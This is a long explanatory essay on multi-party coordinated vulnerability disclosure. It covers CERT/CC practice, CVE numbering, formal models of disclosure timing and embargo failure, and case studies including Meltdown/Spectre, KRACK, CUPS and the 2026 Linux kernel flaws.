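CERT/CC usually shares a draft of its note and the CVE identifier with the vendors and the reporter one or two weeks before publication, who can correct mistakes or object to the wording. On the agreed day, CERT/CC publishes the note, and the vendors and the reporter generally publish their own advisories. Whoever assigned the identifier then publishes the CVE record, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds an entry.

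The common date matters because, as FIRST warns vendors, even publishing a fix can reveal the same flaw in other companies' products. A vendor that finishes early therefore has to choose between protecting its own customers sooner and waiting to protect everyone else's. CERT/CC sees no single right answer, but it reminds impatient vendors that they will probably deal with the same companies in later cases, and that a vendor that repeatedly publishes early is likely to lose advance notice of future vulnerabilities.

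In the MadeYouReset case, some vendors could protect customers early without announcing anything. Fastly, which runs servers on behalf of websites, fixed its version of the software across its network by 2 June, ten weeks before publication. Varnish Software released a corrected version of its commercial product, Varnish Enterprise, on 19 June, but corrected releases of Varnish Cache, the open-source program, came out only on 13 August. Varnish did not give a reason, but a likely one is that anybody can compare two versions of an open-source program and see what changed, so an early release would have risked exposing the flaw. If so, users of the free program waited eight weeks longer for a fix so that users of other companies' software would not be put at risk.

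Work on a note continues after the announcement. Of the 40 vendors with a definite MadeYouReset status, 25 have statements dated before publication day, two on the day and 13 later. Some of the later dates may belong to revised answers. LiteSpeed's statement is dated March 2026, by which time the note was in its 29th revision, but the company had announced on publication day that it was unaffected. People who do not watch CERT/CC's site also need to hear about the note. Coopersmith posted it to a mailing list for open-source security on 13 August and followed it up three days later (Coopersmith, 2025, *HTTP/2 implementations are vulnerable to "MadeYouReset" DoS attack through HTTP/2 control frames*).

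### One flaw, seven identifiers

The CVE rules call for separate identifiers when vendors make the same mistake in their own code and a secure design was possible. MadeYouReset fits that description. The working group responsible for HTTP told CERT/CC that the protocol was not at fault, and some vendors' servers withstood the attack, which shows that a secure design was possible. Six products or components have their own identifiers: IBM WebSphere Liberty, Apache Tomcat, Eclipse Jetty, Netty, Undertow and a product from F5. A seventh identifier, CVE-2025-8671, covers the attack in general. CERT/CC also used it for Varnish, the PHP library AMPHP and others, even though their programmers had clearly not all copied the same code.

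Under a strict reading of the rules, each of those implementations would have received its own number. CERT/CC's policy may explain why that did not happen. CERT/CC normally lets vendors number their own flaws, but it assigns an identifier itself when many vendors are involved, responsibility is unclear and waiting would delay coordination. A general number at least gave everyone a shared reference on publication day.

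Mixing general and product-specific identifiers can mislead deployers, however. Red Hat's status is "not affected" under the general identifier, CVE-2025-8671, but "affected" under those for Tomcat, Jetty, Netty and Undertow. An administrator who searched only for the general identifier could wrongly conclude that Red Hat's products were safe. Netty's status is affected under the general identifier but unknown under its own.

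The number of identifiers per flaw varies just as much in older cases. When vendors finally investigated httpoxy, a flaw in how web servers pass information to other programs, numbering authorities assigned 14 identifiers. A weakness in the design of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, has only one, from 2008. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, briefly had two because more than one party found it, but the second was withdrawn.

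### The FIRST guidelines and the ISO standards

Two international standards cover the basic process. ISO/IEC 29147 deals with receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 with how a vendor investigates and fixes a flaw internally. FIRST describes both as written mainly for vendors and focused on cases with one reporter and one vendor. It worked with the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration to write guidelines for more complicated cases. ISO and IEC followed in 2022 with TR 5895, a technical report that offers guidance on disclosure among multiple parties but sets no requirements.

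FIRST arranges its guidelines by use case, from the simplest to the most difficult:

- Use case 0 is a product with no vulnerability, which FIRST includes for completeness.
- Use case 1 is a vulnerability that affects no users, perhaps because the product is still in development. The vendor can usually fix it alone, but should coordinate if similar products might have the same flaw or if the weakness is of a new type.
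- Use case 2 is coordinated disclosure, the kind CERT/CC ran for MadeYouReset. FIRST lists eight ways in which it can depart from the plan, such as a vendor publishing too early or a finder telling only one of several affected companies.
- Use case 3 is a limited public warning before the fix is ready. It may name the product and the worst possible effect, but gives no hint of how to carry out an attack. On 28 April 2016, for example, the OpenSSL team announced that a release fixing serious flaws would follow on 3 May, which gave users and downstream vendors five days to prepare. FIRST considers this approach common when there are many vendors and secrecy is hard to maintain.
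- Use case 4 is publication or an attack before the vendor knows about the flaw. In January 2015 two researchers presented an attack involving Apache Commons Collections, a library found in many business programs, without telling the project. In November someone published working attacks on several products, again without warning their makers.

FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 4% practised full disclosure and 92% practised some form of coordination, so use case 4 should be fairly rare among researchers who answer surveys. Such surveys do not cover attackers.

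For use case 2, FIRST recommends that downstream vendors keep up with the current release of each component, because taking only the security fixes can leave gaps. This precaution does not depend on advance notice. OpenSSL's developers fixed one flaw in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a vulnerability until May 2016. Vendors that had taken the whole June release were protected eleven months before those that waited for a security fix with a CVE identifier.

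## A formal model of disclosure, and why embargoes weaken as parties are added

OpenSSL's June 2015 release protected vendors by luck, so their good outcome is not evidence that coordination works. Householder and Spring proposed a way to tell luck from skill in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (2022). They listed every order in which the main events of a disclosure can happen, worked out how often each order would occur by chance, and compared the results with real cases.

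### Six events and 32 states

The model follows six events, each with a letter:

- Vendor aware (V): the vendor knows that the flaw exists.
- Fix ready (F): the vendor has a fix that deployers can install.
- Fix deployed (D): deployers have installed it on the vulnerable systems.
- Public aware (P): the public knows that the flaw exists.
- Exploit public (X): someone has published a working method of attack.
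- Attacks observed (A): someone has seen attacks on vulnerable systems.

A vendor cannot fix a flaw it does not know about, and deployers cannot install a fix that does not exist. The three vendor events must therefore happen in the order V, F, D, which leaves four possibilities: none has happened, only V has, V and F have, or all three have. The other three events can happen in any combination, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. In early August 2024, for example, only V had happened for the flaw in the Howyar loader, because its makers knew about the flaw but had no patch, and the public knew nothing.

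A "history" is the order in which all six events happen. There are 720 possible orders, and requiring V, F and D to occur in that sequence leaves 120. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* adds two more rules. If the public learns of a flaw before the vendor does, the vendor learns of it immediately afterwards. If someone publishes an exploit for a secret flaw, the public learns of the flaw immediately afterwards. Only 70 histories satisfy all three rules.

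The model simplifies a good deal. In practice, a small vendor may not notice publicity about its product for weeks, and deployers install a fix over months rather than in a single step. Every history in the model also includes an attack, although many real flaws are never attacked.

### What chance alone would produce

Householder and Spring want each vendor event to happen before the public learns of the flaw, before an exploit becomes public and before attacks begin, which makes nine preferences. They also want the public to learn of the flaw before an exploit becomes public and before attacks begin, and an exploit to become public before attacks begin. They hold this last preference because they think attackers have a bigger advantage when they use a method nobody else has seen, not because they endorse publishing exploits.

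The history V, F, D, P, X, A satisfies all twelve preferences. The worst history (A, X, P, V, F, D) satisfies none of them. Attackers strike first, and the vendor learns of the flaw only after someone has published an exploit.

To find out what chance would produce, the model assumes that every event that could happen next is equally likely. While a flaw is secret, the vendor's next step competes with two events that would end the secrecy, the public learning of the flaw and someone publishing an exploit. The vendor therefore has a one in three chance of learning of the flaw before the public does. It has the same chance of getting its fix ready next, so a fix is ready before the public knows in one case in nine. Deployers have installed the fix by then in one case in 27, or about 4%. The same method gives the chance of every preferred order:

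| | Before the public knows | Before an exploit is public | Before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware | 33% | 67% | 75% |
| Fix ready | 11% | 33% | 38% |
| Fix deployed | 4% | 17% | 19% |
| Public aware | – | 50% | 67% |
| Exploit public | – | – | 50% |

CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* turns the comparison into a score:

skill = (observed rate − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate)

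A score of 1 means that the preferred order always occurred, 0 means that it occurred as often as expected by chance, and a negative score means that it occurred less often than that. For example, a vendor that learns of 70% of its flaws before attacks begin scores −0.2, because the rate expected by chance is 75%. If deployers installed 70% of fixes before the public knew of the flaws, the score would be 0.69, because the rate expected by chance is only 4%.

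### What the data showed

CERT/CC tested the model on two data sets, described in *Observing CVD in the Wild*. One covered 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. Microsoft had a fix ready before the public knew of the flaw in 2,610 cases (97%) and before any observed attack in 2,655 (99%). CERT/CC reports overall skill scores of 0.969 and 0.986, but these equal the raw success rates. Its own skill formula gives 0.965 and 0.977, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

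The other set had 73,474 flaws from public databases. The data end in 2019, but CERT/CC gives the starting year as 2013 in one place and 2015 in another. For 1,186 flaws, an exploit appeared in one of two well-known public collections before the earliest disclosure date. The remaining 98.4% counted as successes, for a score of 0.968. CERT/CC treats this score as an upper limit because the two collections hold only some of the exploits available to attackers.

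Both results are well above chance, but they probably overstate what coordination achieved. A flaw that nobody ever attacks counts as a success for "fix ready before attacks", even if the vendor took years. CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* cites research by the Cyentia Institute in which only 15.6% of the open vulnerabilities found on organisations' systems had known exploits. CERT/CC also acknowledges that it cannot readily test the assumption that events are equally likely. For instance, an exploit may well be more likely once a flaw is public. CERT/CC considers scores above 0.9 reliable evidence of skill, and treats scores near zero as a lack of evidence, not as proof that skill is absent.

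The Microsoft data also provide little evidence about cases with many vendors. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the model to a more varied sample in *The CVE Wayback Machine*. For two years, they recorded traffic to about 300 cloud servers at a time, constantly changing the servers' internet addresses, and identified attacks on 63 newly published flaws in products from 40 vendors. The average score over nine preferences was 0.37. A fix was ready before the public knew about the flaw in just 13% of cases, compared with 11% by chance, a score of 0.02.

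The 40 vendors scored almost fifty times worse than Microsoft largely because of how fixes were counted and which flaws were sampled. Pauley and colleagues had no good data on software patches, so they counted a fix as ready when Cisco released a rule that lets network equipment recognise and block the attack. They then assumed that customers installed the rule at once. Cisco released rules before publication for only eight flaws, and someone affiliated with Cisco had discovered five of those. The score is therefore low mainly because the people who write such rules were usually outside the embargo. The sample also included only flaws that somebody attacked, so it lacked the easy successes in the Microsoft data.

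Their more useful criticism is that the model records the order of events but not the time between them. A rule existed before the first observed attack for only 56% of the flaws, but the rules would have stopped 95% of the attack traffic. When the attack came first, it was often by only a few days. Pauley and colleagues estimated that customers would have had a defence before the first attack in 65% of cases if Cisco had released its rules on the day a flaw was published, in the cases where it took up to 30 days. Giving rule writers advance notice might achieve this, but it would also add them to the embargo.

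### One state per vendor

When a case involves several vendors, each has its own V, F and D, but all share P, X and A, because news of a flaw reaches everyone at once. One vendor gives 4 × 8 = 32 possible states, two give 4 × 4 × 8 = 128, and the seven companies that sold the Howyar loader give 131,072. A vendor may also have to track several products separately. CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* describes the aim of coordination as moving the vendors through the events together, so that the case behaves as much as possible like one with a single vendor.

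Vendors are rarely all ready at the same time. Suppose that four of five vendors have fixes ready and the fifth does not. Under the model, a coordinator should publish for the four and wait for the fifth, but it cannot do both. There is no agreed formula for this case. CERT/CC thinks current practice is roughly to follow the majority unless there is a reason not to, such as the fifth vendor having most of the users or the most dangerous uses.

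CERT/CC proposes judging a finished case by the median skill score across the vendors and by how much the scores vary. The median alone would not show whether the fifth vendor's customers had a fix on publication day.

### Vultron's three processes

Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, built the state model into a proposed protocol, a set of rules and messages that would let the participants' own software exchange information about a case. CISA funded the work. Vultron combines three processes:

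- Report handling, which each participant does separately. A participant receives a report and judges whether it is valid. It then accepts a valid report or defers it, and eventually closes it. It holds an invalid report for a while in case the reporter can supply more evidence. A participant has to accept a report before passing it on.
- Embargo management, which covers the whole case. A case can have only one active embargo at a time.
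- Case state, the six events above, with a separate V, F and D for each vendor.

The processes constrain each other. CERT/CC may have accepted a report that one vendor has deferred and another considers invalid, but the same embargo applies to all three. A participant that considers a report invalid should not propose an embargo for it. No participant may start a new embargo once the flaw or an exploit is public or there is evidence of attacks.

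Householder chose to define the terms before designing message formats. Otherwise, participants might exchange data quickly and accurately and still misunderstand each other. The varied uses of "unknown" in the MadeYouReset note show how this can happen.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), which deals with how to report flaws in AI systems, cites Vultron as a formal model for cases with many parties. However, CERT/CC's *The Vultron Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Protocol* calls it a research project that is "not yet ready for production use".

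### How an embargo starts, changes and ends

Suppose a reporter wants to publish in 45 days and the vendor would like 90. Under the rules in CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* and *Default Embargoes*, they would proceed as follows:

1. At first there is no embargo. If neither side proposes one and neither has a default period in its published policy, none ever applies.
2. The reporter proposes 45 days. The vendor's published default of 90 days also counts as a proposal. If the reporter had proposed nothing, the 90 days would have applied automatically.
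3. The vendor accepts the shorter period, and the 45-day embargo begins immediately.
4. The vendor proposes 90 days as a revision. The 45-day embargo stays in force while they discuss it. If the reporter agrees, the new date replaces the old one; if not, the old one stands.
5. The embargo ends on the agreed date, or earlier if something goes wrong.

Accepting the shorter period makes sense because the two sides disagree only about the time after the first 45 days. A vendor that rejected the offer might get no embargo at all, and the reporter could publish without ever sending the vendor the report. If several revisions are open at once, the participants consider them from the earliest date to the latest and stop at the first one they reject.

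A new participant should accept the existing embargo before anyone shows it the report, and can then ask to revise the embargo. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* gives the example of a vendor whose policy is to publish within seven days. If the embargo has three weeks left, the existing participants might wait two weeks before telling that vendor. This protects the embargo but leaves the vendor only a week to write a fix.

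Embargoes must have a definite end date, usually a few days to a few months away, and participants should not keep extending them to avoid publication. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* distinguishes embargoes from non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts and would take too long to negotiate for each case. Any participant can leave at any time. The embargo continues for the others, who should stop sending information to the participant who left. CERT/CC still asks that participant to keep the vulnerability confidential.

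CERT/CC's *Early Termination* gives three reasons why embargoes end early: other people find the flaw independently, participants leak it, or attackers discover it. An embargo must end immediately if the flaw or an exploit becomes public. It should end if there is evidence that attacks have occurred or that attackers have a working exploit. It may end if attackers seem to know the technical details, or if enough vendors are ready. After it ends, participants may publish but do not have to.

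### An illustrative calculation

CERT/CC warns that an embargo is more likely to fail the more people it includes and the longer it lasts, but gives no figures. The calculation below uses invented rates to show how the two effects combine, so it does not estimate how often real embargoes fail.

Suppose that each of *n* parties has the same probability *p* of leaking the flaw during the embargo, independently of the others. One leak ends the secrecy, so the probability that the flaw stays secret is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the flaw stays secret 90% of the time with 10 parties, 61% with 50 and 37% with 100. With 119 parties, the number of vendors listed in the MadeYouReset note, it stays secret 30% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each party's chance of leaking would have to fall to about 1 in 1,100.

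Some cases involve far more parties, such as the one in which CERT/CC dealt with thousands of Android app vendors. If each of 1,000 parties had a 1% chance of leaking the vulnerability, it would stay secret in about one case in 23,000.

Someone outside the embargo may also find the same flaw. If the chance of this is a constant *r* per day, the probability that secrecy survives *t* days is (1 − *p*)^*n* × (1 − *r*)^*t*. The next table uses *r* = 0.1%. In the middle column, each party's 1% chance of leaking is the same however long the embargo lasts. In the last column, the 1% covers only 45 days, so each party faces that chance twice.

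| Parties | 45 days | 90 days, leak risk fixed | 90 days, leak risk grows with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 83% | 75% |
| 50 | 58% | 55% | 33% |
| 100 | 35% | 33% | 12% |

If the leak risk is fixed, doubling the embargo does little harm. Adding one party reduces secrecy about as much as adding ten days. If the leak risk grows with time, a longer embargo is much more dangerous, especially in large cases. The truth is probably somewhere in between. An employee has more opportunities to mention a flaw in 90 days than in 45, but a vendor can get the publication date wrong just as easily in a short embargo as in a long one.

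The chance of keeping the secret also depends on the daily chance of rediscovery, which AI tools that search the same code could raise. If rediscovery has a 1% chance of happening each day, the chance of keeping the secret is 64% over 45 days and 40% over 90, even if nobody leaks it.

A short list is not always best, because customers of any affected vendor left off it will have no fix on publication day. Suppose that every vendor told in advance finishes its fix in time, and that a leak exposes the customers of all of them. The expected number of vendors whose customers are protected is then *n* × (1 − *p*)^*n*. This number is highest with about 100 vendors if *p* is 1%, and with about 50 if *p* is 2%. Adding parties with nothing to fix lowers it, unless they help in some other way, such as by writing detection rules.

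### Where the assumptions fail

Several of the assumptions are unrealistic, and they do not all err in the same direction:

- Parties do not all have the same chance of leaking. If the average stays at 1%, unequal risks make the calculation too optimistic. Imagine that 98 of 100 parties never leak and the other two each leak half the time. Secrecy then survives in 25% of cases, not 37%. In practice a coordinator that knows which two they are can tell them last.
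- Leaks are not independent. One break-in at a shared mailing list could expose several parties' information at once. When leaks cluster like this, more cases escape without any leak than the formula predicts, so the calculation is too pessimistic for a given value of *p*.
- Parties do not all join on the first day. A coordinator that notifies vendors in waves gives the later ones less time to leak, which also makes the calculation too pessimistic.
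- Rediscovery is not independent of what the parties do. CERT/CC warns that even a casual remark about finding something interesting in a product can set other people looking. More parties mean more such remarks, so the calculation is too optimistic.
- The daily chance of rediscovery is not constant. Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, reported on research that found 20% of Android's rediscovered flaws were found again in the same month and another 20% within three months. A rate based on a whole year would therefore understate the danger at the start. One based on the first month would exaggerate the cost of extending an embargo from 45 to 90 days.
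- Rediscovery does not always end secrecy. A second finder may report the flaw privately and join the embargo, so the calculation is too pessimistic here. Even a friendly rediscovery can cause trouble, however. Google and the security company Codenomicon found Heartbleed at about the same time, and when the second report arrived, the OpenSSL team suspected a leak and the flaw quickly became public.

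The formula also treats every failure as equally bad. A leak the day before publication, when most vendors have fixes ready, does much less harm than one in the first week, when none do. The state model captures part of this difference because it records which vendors had reached "fix ready" when the public found out.

The value of *p* is the biggest unknown. MadeYouReset apparently stayed secret until its publication date, which would have been unlikely if each of 119 vendors had a 1% chance of leaking it. The real chance may be much lower than 1%, CERT/CC may have told fewer vendors in advance than the note lists, or the participants may have been lucky.

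## How coordination between vendors breaks down

MadeYouReset stayed secret until its agreed date. In three of the four cases below, the vulnerability became public five to ten days early. In the fourth case, KRACK, one vendor released its fix almost seven weeks before the public announcement.

| Case | Vendors first told | Planned publication | Actual publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown and Spectre (processors) | June 2017 | 9 January 2018 | 3 January 2018 |
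| KRACK (Wi-Fi) | Mid-July 2017 | End of August 2017, later extended | 16 October 2017 |
| CUPS (printing on Linux) | 5 September 2024 | 6 October 2024 | 26 September 2024 |
| Dirty Frag (Linux kernel) | 30 April 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 7 May 2026 |

### Leaving out the government and some vendors

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in how processors speed up their work. They let a program read memory it should not be able to access. Google's Project Zero told Intel and other companies about them in June 2017. It extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on defences.

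In a letter to leaders of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Intel (2018) described two rounds of notification. A core group of companies developed the defences first. Intel then gave some of its customers, including computer makers and cloud providers, as much information as they needed to test and install those defences, on condition that they keep it confidential until 9 January.

News of Meltdown and Spectre got out six days early. The companies had to announce the flaws a day after The Register reported on them, according to TechYes' *Intel meltdown spectre no us goverment warning*. US-CERT, a government response team whose work CISA later took over, learned of the flaws from the public disclosure on 3 January, as did CERT/CC. The first CERT advice was to replace the affected processors, and a later version told people to install patches instead. The mistake is understandable,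 because the coordinators had only just heard of flaws that the vendors had been studying for six months.

The House committee wrote to Intel and six other technology companies on 24 January and published their replies on 22 February, according to SC Magazine. Nellis (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*, that current and former officials worried the flaws might affect national security. Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs* mentions another complaint, based on earlier reports that Intel had told Chinese companies before it told the US government.

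Intel defended the small group on three grounds. It had seen no sign that attackers were using the flaws. It thought the risk to industrial control systems was low, because most of them cannot run untrusted programs. It also argued that telling the operators of such systems would not have produced defences sooner but would have made a leak more likely. Nellis reported that Intel had seen no need to tell the authorities. But Intel also wrote that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, so the disagreement was at least partly about timing. It gave no date for the briefing, which had not happened when the news broke.

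Intel's point about speed is a good reason to leave out people who cannot help write a fix, but a weaker reason to leave out a coordinator, which has to tell hospitals, utilities and government agencies what to do on publication day. Microsoft's early warnings went beyond the companies developing defences, because it gave several antivirus companies weeks of notice to avoid compatibility problems. Intel based its view of industrial systems on their "generally understood characteristics" and did not mention in its letter any discussion with the people who ran them.

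CERT/CC could do nothing before 3 January because nobody had told it. The vendors could have told it a week or two before publication, which would probably have given it enough time to prepare accurate advice. Telling CERT/CC early has drawbacks, however. It adds another party, and CERT/CC may share what it knows with its sponsors, so a company that tells CERT/CC may in effect be telling the US government. Other governments may then ask why they had to wait. Chinese law has since limited this choice for vendors in China.

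Later in 2018, Senator John Thune and Representative Greg Walden wrote to CERT/CC asking for improvements. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, they also warned that notifying companies late increases the risk when those companies need to test patches extensively before applying them. Intel told Congress that it was still deciding what lessons to draw, but it stood by the principle of telling a limited group first.

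### One vendor patches before the others

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, found a weakness in WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, the access point sends it a message that prompts it to install an encryption key, and repeats the message if it gets no reply. An attacker within range can exploit this to make the device install the same key again, which resets a counter that keeps each packet's encryption different. The attacker can then decrypt some of the traffic. Vanhoef called this a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

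Vanhoef writes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that he first notified vendors around 14 July 2017, contacting those whose products he had tested. Their replies convinced him that the fault was in the Wi-Fi standard and not just in a few products, so he brought in CERT/CC, which notified a much wider group of vendors on 28 August.

OpenBSD, a free operating system, was one of the vendors in the first group. Vanhoef had sent its developers a suggested patch and a tentative deadline of around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads the project, objected that having to hold back a finished fix for a month discouraged open-source programmers. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD release the fix without explaining what it was for. OpenBSD did so on 30 August, two days after CERT/CC's notice and 47 days before the public announcement.

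Vanhoef came to regret the compromise that let OpenBSD patch early, because someone could have discovered the flaw by examining the patch while most other vendors were still working on theirs. Fichtner (2017), in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, pointed out that 30 August matched the deadline that applied before CERT/CC joined, so the date was hardly a special favour. The embargo rules that Householder later proposed support this view, because they keep an agreed date unless the participants accept a new one. Vanhoef could not tell whether attackers had used the flaw, so there is no way to know whether the early patch harmed anyone.

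CERT/CC gives three options for a case that includes a vendor unwilling to wait for slower ones:

- Shorten the embargo to suit the fast vendor.
- Tell the fast vendor later, when the others are nearly ready.
- Tell the fast vendor nothing and let it catch up after publication. CERT/CC considers this nearly always the worst choice.

None of these options would have worked well for KRACK by the time CERT/CC sent its notice. OpenBSD had already known for six weeks, and keeping the August deadline would have given the other vendors only a few days. CERT/CC could have asked OpenBSD to hold its patch for another seven weeks, but it had already objected to one month. The best chance to avoid the problem was in July, when Vanhoef could have set a later date if he had realised how many vendors were involved.

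Vanhoef said that in future cases OpenBSD would receive notices closer to the end of an embargo. With KRACK, later notice would have done little harm to OpenBSD's users, because a suggested patch already existed. But if a flaw took weeks to fix, OpenBSD might be unable to protect its users by publication day.

Users of another free operating system, FreeBSD, may have had this problem with KRACK itself. FreeBSD's developers were still sharing patches on a mailing list on the day of the announcement. Fichtner (2017), in *WPA2 vulnerabilities*, asked whether CERT/CC had forgotten to tell them when it extended the deadline.

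### The case material leaks

CUPS is the printing system on most Linux computers. In *Attacking UNIX Systems via CUPS, Part I* (2024), Simone Margaritelli, writing as evilsocket, described how an attacker could use it to take control of someone else's machine. A component that looked for printers accepted messages from any address, including those on the open internet. The attacker could use it to add a fake printer with a command hidden in the printer's description, and the computer ran the command when somebody printed to the fake printer.

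Margaritelli reported this to OpenPrinting, the project that maintains the component, on 5 September 2024. Some Linux distributors heard about the flaws through CERT/CC's VINCE platform. According to *CUPS printing system vulnerabilities* (Solar Designer, 2024), one of these distributors planned to tell a private mailing list for distributors' security teams on 30 September, with publication on 6 October.

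The CUPS vulnerabilities became public in stages. On 23 September Margaritelli announced on X that he had found a severe flaw in all Linux systems, but did not name CUPS. The next day someone posted links to OpenPrinting's reports on BreachForums, a hacking forum. Varonis' *New CVEs in OpenPrinting CUPS Software* (2024) confirmed that the links were genuine, although the reports were still private. Margaritelli's full original report was online by 26 September, according to *CUPS printing system vulnerabilities* (Esler, 2024) from Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu distribution. The participants agreed to publish at 20:00 UTC that day.

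Margaritelli wrote that the leaked text was the exact version he had shared only in VINCE, including a working attack. He concluded that VINCE had a backdoor, an insider who leaked, or no vetting of the people added to a case. If he is right about the text, the leak came from VINCE or from someone with access to the case there. The person responsible is still unknown, and a break-in at any one vendor could also have caused the leak. CERT/CC's two-person check casts doubt on his claim about vetting, but CERT/CC may not know everyone who can read a case because vendors often manage their own members.

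CERT/CC does not seem to have explained the leak publicly. Computer Weekly gave a different account, reporting that limited details had appeared on GitHub, where OpenPrinting keeps its code.

After a leak, CERT/CC advises ending the embargo, publishing whatever guidance exists and speeding up the fixes. It advises against punishing suspected leakers, though participants can choose whom to work with in future. The group handling CUPS largely followed this advice. It waited a few hours so that distributors could prepare the available patches, and OpenPrinting reported that most of Ubuntu's fixes were in place by publication. Participants in VINCE had several hours' warning, according to a message from Coopersmith that Solar Designer passed on, while people who depended on the public announcement had two hours.

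A coordinator could reduce the damage from a leak by giving working attack code only to vendors that ask for it. But vendors use this code to check their patches, so some vendors without it might ship a fix that does not work.

The publicity also led other people to look at the same component. Within days, Peter van Dijk had reported another flaw in it, which the internet company Akamai had also found independently. OpenPrinting eventually removed the old printer-finding feature.

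### Vendors dispute the flaw or do not answer

The leak ended a case that was already going badly. Margaritelli spent about two days on the research and, by his own count, 22 days arguing with the developers and others in the case, mostly over whether the problems deserved attention. He accused the developers of dismissing him because he had criticised their design. He said he posted on X to make them change their priorities, and that his posts led to more fixes than all the earlier discussion.

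OpenPrinting's account is less dramatic. Its lead developer had been away for part of the time, and Michael Sweet, who wrote CUPS, had stepped in to prepare patches. The lead developer thanked Margaritelli for his work but thought he had greatly exaggerated the danger. *The CUPS Vulnerability* (2024), a blog post by another developer, also questioned the need for hype, because that developer had often got bugs fixed by reporting them and waiting.

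Part of the dispute was about severity. Margaritelli had announced a CVSS score of 9.9 out of 10, which he said came from a Red Hat engineer's estimate in VINCE. The final scores were between 8.4 and 9.1. OpenPrinting considered attacks from the internet unlikely because computers with CUPS are usually on protected local networks. Yet when Margaritelli scanned the internet, hundreds of thousands of devices responded to his test message. An attacker still needed someone to print to the fake printer, and the commands then ran with limited rights.

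CERT/CC has clearer rules for vendors that refuse or go silent than for vendors that keep arguing:

- If a vendor has considered a report and declines to act, the reporter has no further obligation to coordinate with it. The reporter can publish or ask a coordinator for help.
- If a vendor stops replying, CERT/CC counts it as unresponsive after at least two weeks of repeated attempts, provided that the agreed publication date has passed. If there was no agreed date, at least six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last reply. A reporter who then decides to publish should send the vendor a copy a few days ahead.
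- If the reporter cannot find a contact at all, publication may help next time, because such vendors often become easier to reach once one or two of their flaws are public.
- If a vendor has a history of threatening researchers, a coordinator can pass on the report without revealing who wrote it.

OpenPrinting did not fit any of these descriptions. It kept replying, its developers were writing patches, and the agreed date was still ten days away when the case collapsed. CERT/CC's more general advice for a case that is going wrong amounts to encouraging cooperation and bringing in a coordinator, but this case already had a coordinator.

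CERT/CC could have helped most by reproducing the attack itself in the first week and telling both sides what it found. That would have settled whether the attack worked, though not how much it mattered. It would also have taken technical staff time from other cases, and a coordinator that gives a verdict may find it harder to mediate neutrally afterwards.

Some of the dispute was still unresolved at publication. Margaritelli's article also described a memory error and a timing error that he had reported in the same component, and he said that nobody had acknowledged or fixed either of them. He wrote that he would not use coordinated disclosure again, although he already had another in progress. If other researchers draw the same conclusion, vendors will get less warning about later flaws.

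A coordinator can publicly list a vendor as affected even if the vendor doesn't respond. In a 2004 note about an earlier CUPS flaw, CERT/CC listed Debian, a Linux distribution, as affected and gave the date it had been in touch with Debian, although Debian had sent no statement. Deployers can use such an entry, but CERT/CC has to determine whether the vendor is affected without the vendor's help. That would be a lot of work in a case like MadeYouReset, which involved 119 vendors.

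### A public fix gives the flaw away

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, do most of their work in public, so a security fix usually becomes visible to everyone before the companies that package Linux can deliver it to their users. Two cases in the spring of 2026 turned out very differently.

The security company Theori reported the first flaw, Copy Fail, on 23 March. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux computer take full control of that computer. According to InfoQ (2026), the fix entered the main public version of the kernel on 1 April and Theori announced the flaw on 29 April. Anyone could have studied the fix during those four weeks, but no attack seems to have become public. The major distributions began shipping fixes only in the days after the announcement, but a working attack was public within 24 hours, according to UCLA (2026). On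 1 May, CISA listed the flaw as exploited, according to Tom's Hardware's *CISA flags actively exploited ‘Copy Fail’ Linux kernel flaw enabling root takeover*.

On 30 April Hyunwoo Kim privately reported Dirty Frag, a pair of similar flaws that an attacker could combine to take full control. This time the fix gave the secret away within two days:

1. On 5 May a kernel developer, Steffen Klassert, published a fix for one of the two flaws. Brad Spengler, another Linux security specialist, publicly remarked that it looked like the same kind of bug as Copy Fail, according to a timeline quoted by James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*.
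2. On 7 May Kim sent the details to the distributors' private mailing list. In Kim's own timeline, which john_strinlai reposted on the forum Hacker News, the embargo was to last five days. Everyone agreed that Kim would publish if an outsider released an attack first.
3. Someone released an attack the same day. Kim then published the full details at the maintainers' request, according to The Record.

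iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* described this as an independent discovery. A programmer called SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, gave another explanation for at least one of the attacks in circulation. SiCk had written it by studying the public fix and had no information from inside the embargo. If this was the attack that ended the embargo, a smaller or more trustworthy mailing list would have made no difference.

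The early publication left many users without protection. The second flaw had no patch in the kernel, and Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu and other distributions had no fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*. In a message quoted in Schaumann's *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (2026), Kim later wrote that the 5 May fix had also accidentally opened another flaw for about nine days, though others dispute this.

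The disclosure of Dirty Frag might have gone better if the distributors had heard about it before 5 May, or if the developers had held back the first fix until the second was ready. But holding back a fix means fewer people can review and test it, which is a drawback if hurried patches can create new flaws. It also leaves users exposed for longer if attackers already know about the problem.

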